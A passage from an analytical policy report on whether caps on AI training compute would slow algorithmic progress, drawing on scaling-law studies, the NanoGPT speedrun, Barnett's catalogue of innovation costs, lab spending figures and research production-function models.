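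Even the lower total depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiment used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). That is almost five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. The LSTM extrapolation is much longer, because the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10^17 FLOP and an LSTM would need more than 10^25 to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22.

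Over such a distance, small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the lines fixed to the losses they had measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap.

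The broader finding is less fragile, because the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every variation. Only a large error in the LSTM's slope would make its line parallel to the Transformer's. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but poor evidence that the total gain in 2023 was 3,360-fold.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

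The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, not in model design. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for making this choice. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose model was named Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

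Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period at the start of training the same length in every run. The Kaplan team's rule worked fairly well near the scales they had tested, but its errors grew as developers applied it to larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of these errors by treating the Chinchilla scaling law as correct:

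L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a training run of 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, and the scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.03. The Chinchilla rule gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.91. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could have reached a loss of 2.03 with only 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, an efficiency gain of about 18 times.

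Repeating the calculation at other scales shows how the gain grows:

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18× |

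If regulators had capped all runs at 10^20 FLOP in 2020, the mistake would have had almost no effect on developers' results, and correcting it would barely have counted as progress. How much the correction contributed to past progress is uncertain, because for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows which rule the developers followed. Developers can also make this gain only once.

### Progress compared with what?

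When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one design but use about 4.1 times as much training compute each year, matching the growth in notable models. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the Transformer's lead widens with scale. Its advantage over ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, is always twofold, so the rate of progress measured against them is zero.

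Both figures are correct, but the second is much more useful to a government considering a cap. No leading developer would be training LSTMs without a cap. The Transformer's lead over LSTMs grows because Transformers make better use of additional compute, so a developer who can't add compute gains nothing more from it.

### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large models. They estimated each gain from published results. For instance, the original Transformer matched the best earlier translation systems using one-twentieth to one-fiftieth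 of their compute.

They then tested several innovations in nanoGPT, a simple open-source version of GPT-2, using models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps it took to reach the same loss with and without each innovation. A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Innovation | Group | Gain estimated from published work | Gain in the 50-million model | Gain in the 110-million model |
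|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
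| The three independent methods combined | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues emphasise the combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, which they take as evidence that researchers could keep improving models if compute were frozen. They also note that the largest estimated gains all come from compute-dependent innovations. Henry Josephson, a co-author, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), suggesting that these innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

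The experiments support the classification less well than this suggests. The combined gain from layer normalisation and rotary encoding fell by almost half in the larger model, though it should have stayed about the same if the two were independent of compute. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention improved with scale, but neither did better than the unmodified model. The experiments used only two sizes of model, both small and neither trained to completion, so it's impossible to know whether these trends would continue. The case for large compute-dependent gains therefore comes mainly from the published results, which Sanderson and colleagues did not test themselves.

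Multi-query attention also shows that a method can depend on scale without saving training compute. A Transformer contains many "attention heads", which look for different relationships between tokens. Each head normally stores its own information about every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one set, which slightly reduces quality but saves a great deal of memory. In the original 2019 experiments, training took about as long, but the part of the model that generates text ran about 12 times faster. Josephson explains that this benefit attracted little notice at first because the models were small and memory was not a major constraint. Developers later used the method in much larger models, including Google's PaLM. The method's compute-equivalent gain of 1 measures only training compute, so it leaves out this benefit. A cap on training compute would leave the benefit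 largely intact because it comes when people use the model.

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain and classify it as compute-dependent. The 11-fold figure is weak because it comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in much more than their use of experts. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two more detailed studies. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain increases with compute. If these studies are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

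### What would continue under a cap

Under a cap set at the size of today's largest runs, developers would keep the efficiency gains they already have. In the numerical example at the start of this section, a developer limited to 10^26 FLOP would keep the full 512-fold advantage over the older method but could not reach 10^27, where the advantage would double again. Progress at a fixed amount of compute would continue, but the evidence suggests that it has been slower than the headline estimates.

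Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown allows a rough estimate of the gains for a developer who had already adopted the Transformer in 2017 and could never use more than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a run. By 2023, the Chinchilla correction would have given this developer a 3.7-fold gain and scale-independent improvements a further 2.6-fold, for a total of almost tenfold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Adding a threefold gain from better data raises the rate to about 1.75-fold a year, close to the 1.57-fold in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. At 1.5-fold a year, four years under a fixed cap would multiply effective compute by about 5, compared with 81 if efficiency tripled every year.

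Forethought concludes from this kind of evidence that if much of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability depended on larger training runs, a firm limit on their size would work better than Scher and colleagues assumed. The case for the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' treaty would then be weaker.

That conclusion depends heavily on what the experiments left out. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, and their models read only 128 tokens at a time, too few to show the value of methods for handling long documents. Their account also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of improvement. Epoch AI observes that models became more capable in the year before its article, though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent pretraining methods cannot easily explain that improvement, and Epoch AI thinks better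 data is the more likely cause. A rate of 1.5-fold a year may therefore be a reasonable estimate for model design under a cap but far too low for AI development as a whole.

The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, so reinforcement learning may barely work on weak models. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely but says nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. If the main requirement is a capable enough starting model, a cap at today's frontier would do little to prevent further gains, because developers already have such models. A cap low enough to make them start again with much weaker models could prevent more of those gains.

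Progress at fixed compute could also be faster in future than it was in the past. If different methods become useful at different scales, the history of smaller models is weak evidence about what remains to be found at 10^26 FLOP. Researchers have had only a few years to explore that scale, and under a cap they would have longer. Progress in model design has also been uneven. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone supplied 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale. If researchers found another innovation of that size under a cap, developers could immediately use its full advantage at the permitted scale. The estimate of 1.5-fold a year assumes that no such innovation arrives. The chance of one depends partly on whether researchers could recognise it without experiments larger than the cap allows.

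Caps far below the frontier would also change which methods are worth using. Developers would lose much of the benefit of methods that work best in large models, but some others would become more valuable, including some that the largest laboratories no longer find useful. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when compute is plentiful. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding also helped more in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models.

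## How much compute algorithmic research needs

A new method helps a developer under a cap only if researchers can find it and confirm that it works with the compute the cap allows. Researchers usually first test an idea on a small model that trains in minutes or hours. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison on a "scaling ladder", a series of larger models built with the same recipe, and extrapolate the results to the size they care about. Developers often then do "derisking runs", large trials meant to expose problems before they commit months of chip time to the final run.

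### From a small test to a frontier model

The optimiser Muon went through all of these stages in about two years. For nearly a decade, almost every developer had used AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon updates a hidden layer's parameters together as a matrix, spreading each update evenly across the matrix's directions instead of concentrating it in a few. It first appeared in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight H100s. The initial time to beat was 45 minutes, so a trial used at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

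Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained with Muon at a much larger scale. It uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as a speedrun trial. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonlight's developers reached this scale by adding weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and carefully adjusting the size of the updates.

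In larger runs, Muon can also cause attention logits, the raw scores that set how strongly each token draws on the others, to grow until training becomes unstable. Developers responded with QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters that produce a score whenever it passes a threshold. The Chinese model Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another large model, describes further engineering work to divide Muon's matrix calculations among many chips and fit its data into their memory. Microsoft has since used Muon to train MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

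Small experiments can reveal some of the problems that arise in large training runs in advance. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the growth of attention logits in small models by raising the learning rate, and a fix used in large models also worked in the small ones. But the researchers knew what to look for because others had already seen the instability at scale.

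A gain can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Muon and similar optimisers were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times in the largest. If that trend continued, Muon would help little at the frontier. However, *How to Scale Second-Order Optimization* found that Muon kept a speedup of about 1.4 or more when researchers correctly adjusted settings such as the learning rate for each model size. Wrong settings could push the speedup below 1.1. A laboratory that could run only one large test might therefore reject a good method because of one badly chosen setting.

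A developer might also accept a poor algorithmic change if it tests the change against a badly tuned baseline. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a proposed change to Muon's weight decay in 81 runs on tiny models of increasing size, none with more than 15 million active parameters. Most of the reported gain disappeared once the older method had equally good settings, though a small real advantage remained and grew with model size. Eighty-one runs take very little compute at that scale, but no developer has enough compute to repeat them near the frontier.

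### Progress at a fixed small scale

The speedrun shows how far research can go without larger runs. Contestants compete to reach a fixed loss fastest on the same eight chips. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

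Progress in the contest was far faster than the 1.6- to 1.7-fold yearly gain in FLOP efficiency that METR cites for the period since GPT-2's release in 2019. Much of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and only 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. Some of the borrowed techniques came from people with far more than eight chips, so the contest cannot show that a field limited to such hardware would have found them.

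Still, contestants didn't run out of ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR classifies a third of the later records as inventions, compared with one of the first 20.

The main cost of this research is labour. METR estimated in July 2026 that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human work. At $2 per H100-hour, a record-speed run costs about 40 cents, so the same money would buy more than 6,000 runs. A cap on compute would therefore barely slow this work. More researchers, or AI systems able to replace them, could speed it up. Four records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent, but METR judged none of these contributions to be deep.

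It is hard to know how many of the contest's gains carry over to large models. METR calls only Muon a "breakthrough", meaning a new idea that others adopt widely. Many of the borrowed techniques had already proved useful elsewhere. Later inventions such as Paired Head Attention, a new attention mechanism, are more doubtful, as are the many small adjustments that may suit only a model of this size. METR warns that what helps at 124 million parameters may not matter at 100 billion. One clear success in two years is modest, but it came from experiments small enough to fit under every compute limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The treaty's separate restrictions on research might still have stopped it.

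### What 36 innovations cost

Muon is a single case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued a broader sample in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail.

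For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). He estimated that the experiments in the Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations. Their inventors had to check speed and memory use over a few training steps, but didn't need to train a whole model to check its quality.

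Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. About half would have survived a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have survived a hardware limit of eight H100s, or about 8,000 TFLOP/s. But the two caps block different research, as four of his examples show:

| Innovation | Total operations | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Cap at GPT-2's compute | Cap of eight H100s |
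|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 85 | Allowed | Allowed |
| ZeRO (2019) | Negligible | 50,000 | Allowed | Blocked |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2,540 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown | Blocked | Possible, but slow |

Neither cap would have prevented the Transformer's development. Eight H100s running at full speed could repeat all the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need" in less than an hour and a half.

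ZeRO saves memory when a developer trains one model on many chips. It divides data such as the optimiser's records among the chips, where normally each chip would hold a full copy. Testing this takes almost no FLOP, so even a very strict FLOP cap would allow it, but it does require a cluster as fast as about 50 H100s. A hardware cap would prevent the test, but it would also remove most of the reason for it, because a developer with eight chips has no large cluster to coordinate. The same is true of nearly all the innovations that exceed Barnett's eight-chip limit, which are mostly ways to spread training across many chips. Blocking them would therefore do little to slow the search for methods that save FLOP.

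Chinchilla's experiments, by contrast, used about 50 times GPT-2's compute because the researchers had to train many models of different sizes. Eight H100s could do that much computation in five months at full speed, or perhaps a year in practice. Barnett also considers a FLOP budget that resets at intervals, for instance 10^21 a month. At that rate, the Chinchilla experiments would take almost nine years.

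FlashAttention shows why a project can use more compute than it needs. The method reorganises the attention calculation so that a chip moves less data in and out of memory, without changing the mathematical result. The 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP came from training models to demonstrate the benefit. A cap of 10^20 FLOP would rule out those demonstrations, but a team short of compute could have shown most of the benefit with a tiny fraction of it.

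### Why recent innovations cost more

Barnett's "about half" is an average over a catalogue that goes back to 2014. Sorting his table by date gives a less reassuring picture for anyone who expects research to continue under a strict cap:

| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number within 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 22 | 17 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The median innovation from 2024 used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 60 times the cap. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, Barnett finds that total operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips cannot explain most of the growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.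 Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might then slow algorithmic progress, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

These trends show how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Barnett finds that teams with faster hardware also used more operations. At least six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These developers had large clusters and good reason to test a method close to the size they planned to use.

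How fast experiments grow matters for forecasts of research that AI systems carry out themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software alone probably could not produce runaway progress if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. In Barnett's catalogue, experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, while the largest runs grew about fivefold. A cap on individual runs would ease the problem further. If no developer may exceed 10^26 FLOP, nobody needs to know whether a method works at 10^27, and a laboratory that keeps buying chips can run more tests close to the permitted size each year.

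### Missing costs and possible savings

Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This leaves out failed attempts, early explorations, and later work to confirm that the innovation still helps at scale. If he had included Muon and counted only its first experiments, it would have seemed to need extremely little compute, because the 10^23 FLOP for Moonlight came later. He also leaves out the compute used for the earlier research that each innovation builds on. His analysis doesn't cover post-training or closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often run the largest experiments.

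However, researchers under a cap would use their compute more efficiently. They could use smaller models, abandon weak ideas sooner, or keep their chips busy for longer. Barnett argues that they would probably also work on different problems, such as finding methods that suit small models.

Both kinds of error change the overall result less than one might expect, because the compute figures in his table range from 10^18 to almost 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, 21 of the 36 innovations survive. If researchers could do the same work with a fifth of the compute, 24 would survive. If the work actually needed ten times the published compute, 15 would, assuming that the nine innovations listed as needing negligible compute still did.

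Some ways of saving compute would also make the research less reliable. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a team that stops experiments early may discard the better one.

Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, and he suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each one with its compute-equivalent gain. The two most valuable innovations in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction are the Transformer and Chinchilla. In Barnett's table, the Transformer took among the least compute to develop and Chinchilla among the most, so an innovation's value seems to be a poor predictor of the compute needed to find it.

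### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts include spending on failed experiments, which published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from investor documents that journalists had seen. These listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion in 2024 and total research and development compute to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days.

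Final runs came to about a tenth of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public:

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
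| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works elsewhere. MiniMax did spend a larger share on them, but Z.ai did not.

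Later figures show OpenAI's totals growing but not how it divided them between experiments and final runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included. OpenAI's accounts put all research and development spending, which covers more than compute, at $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget.

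These figures are hard to reconcile with Barnett's. The published compute figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute outside its final runs. At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at a fifth of their full speed, that would buy about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the total for the 36 innovations.

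Part of the gap comes from work outside Barnett's scope, including post-training, video models and synthetic data. Part must come from failed ideas and large-scale validation. But a rich lab will also run any experiment whose expected benefit exceeds its cost, including many it could do without. The spending is good evidence that OpenAI finds experiments valuable, since it could have put the money into larger final runs, but much weaker evidence of how much progress would slow if the company had to give up half of them.

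A per-run cap at the size of the largest final run would leave almost all spending on experiments untouched. Larsen and Dean's proposal would not, because experiments count towards its limit of 15% of total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving users. Reducing research and development to 15% of the total would cut its compute by about 70%.

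### Whether researchers are short of compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, that each copy worked 30 times as fast, and that compute for experiments kept growing at its recent pace. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in research labour would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

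The five researchers interviewed also described small experiments as standard practice, limited more by the time it takes to write code than by compute. This fits the costs in the speedrun. They worried about methods that fail in small models but work in large ones, though one researcher thought that carefully choosing the smallest informative scale could partly solve this. The sample is small and comes from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought says these researchers probably expect faster progress than most of the field.

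*Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, with little difference between universities and industry. Researchers who already used large amounts of compute were the exception and said they needed more. A tight cap on total compute would therefore most affect frontier model developers. The researchers Forethought interviewed had been told to assume that their compute would keep growing, so even their lowest guess, a doubling of the pace, may be too high for a laboratory under such a cap.

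## What models predict when research compute stops growing

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates the speed of discovery to what researchers put in. The economist Charles Jones published the general form in 1995. A simple version for algorithms is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, E is the compute researchers use for experiments each year, and k is a constant.

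The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, the same doubling raises it by only about 40%, perhaps because teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency, A, divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

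### Four years with frozen experiments

If E stops growing, E^λ becomes a constant. Let A equal 1 at the start of the freeze and let g be its growth rate at that moment. The formula is then dA/dt = g × A^(1−β), which integrates to A^β = 1 + β × g × t. The gain after t years is therefore

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Efficiency keeps rising, but more slowly each year. If it was tripling each year before the freeze, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the gains are as follows:

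| Years after the freeze | Old rate continues | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 2.4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 2 | 9× | 4.4× | 3.2× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 27× | 7.0× | 4.3× | 2.8× |
| 4 | 81× | 10× | 5.4× | 3.1× |

This is an illustration, because nobody has measured β well. When E grows steadily, the formula's growth rate for A settles at λ/β times that of E, and one estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. If that is right, β is roughly equal to λ. A β of 2 would then mean that doubling the experiments quadruples the speed of progress, which is hard to believe. A gain of about fivefold or more over four years is therefore more likely, if the starting rate really is threefold a year. With the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year estimated earlier for model design at a fixed scale, and a β of 1, the gain would be only 2.6-fold.

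### Moving compute from large runs to experiments

A cap on total compute or hardware could freeze E, but a cap on individual runs would not. A cap on runs might raise E at first, because the developer could test ideas on the chips meant for a larger final run. If E rises by a factor of m, the initial growth rate rises from g to m^λ × g.

In 2024, final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, so moving all of that to experiments would have raised E by only about 11%. With λ and β both equal to 1, the four-year gain would be 5.9-fold instead of 5.4-fold. A laboratory that had spent half its compute on final runs could double E, for a four-year gain of 9.8-fold.

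Continued growth matters much more than this one-off transfer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If developers limited to 10^26 FLOP per run kept adding experiment compute at their old pace, the formula would predict no slowdown in A, and the gain after four years would be the full 81-fold. In practice that pace would probably fall somewhat, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and a cap that holds back the models would leave less money for experiments.

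### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the same production function to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, so that

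growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate, the equation becomes

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The time horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at steady rates for years, so Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ was constant. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

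Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same methods, so if γ is constant, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic graph of time horizon against compute, and all the lines should have the same slope. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. Correcting for the larger Llama models' inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 94.9%. The slope, 0.454, means ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

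The fit is good, but it tests only how training compute affects capability, not whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, the assumption that matters most for a cap. Whitfill and colleagues adopted that assumption partly for simplicity, and acknowledge that it rules out runaway progress from software alone.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its historical rate. Models that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than they would at the historical rate. There is also weak evidence that γ falls as models grow, which would lengthen the delays. For example, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be seven years instead of two.

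This forecast describes a slowdown. Applying the proportional rule to a complete freeze, where it implies no progress at all, would be a mistake because the rule describes the path that A approaches in the long run. Whitfill and colleagues think A gets close to that path within months while compute grows quickly. With compute frozen, A takes far longer to get close, and the same production function still allows a fivefold gain in the first four years.

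A cap on training runs alone would have a milder effect, because C would stop growing while E continued to grow. With a λ/β of 0.95, better algorithms account for about 49% of the growth in effective compute, so the time horizon would keep growing at roughly half its former rate. The common capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks gave a similar result.

### Faster growth since 2024

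Evidence against the assumption of steady growth appeared two months after the forecast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The time horizon therefore grew about 3.6-fold a year since 2019 and about 17-fold a year since 2024, but compute growth had not accelerated to match.

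Changes to the test may explain part of the difference. METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. However, the old tasks alone gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the faster growth does not depend on the new ones.

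*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests two explanations for the acceleration. Progress may depend less on compute than people had thought. Or the acceleration may be temporary, because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute and laboratories could scale it up quickly without faster growth in their budgets. They can't keep doing this once reinforcement learning takes a large share. The author favours the second explanation and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

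If the acceleration was temporary, the proportional rule could still hold in the long run, but Whitfill and colleagues' dates would be too late. By the post's arithmetic, two years of faster growth made models' time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. If progress now needs less compute, the rule is wrong. In either case, a cap on total compute would not have prevented the acceleration, because laboratories achieved it mainly by using their training compute differently.

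### How far labour can replace experiments

The simple production function omits researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, giving labour a weight of about two-thirds and compute one-third, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They assumed that OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems can do the research, labour could grow thousands of times faster than that, and the result would depend on how well labour can replace compute.

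Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, its σ is 2, and the inputs are good substitutes. If it hardly changes the ratio, σ is close to zero. Each researcher then needs a roughly fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers without extra compute would have little to do.

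A standard formula for research effort, which keeps σ constant, is

F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is labour, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight at the start. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute does not:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | No ceiling |
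| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

When σ is below 1, frozen compute limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress, however many are added. AI company researchers interviewed by Forethought in 2024 guessed that 900 times the research labour would speed up progress 2- to 20-fold. Their guesses correspond to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93 in this formula if λ is 1, so they all imply such a limit.

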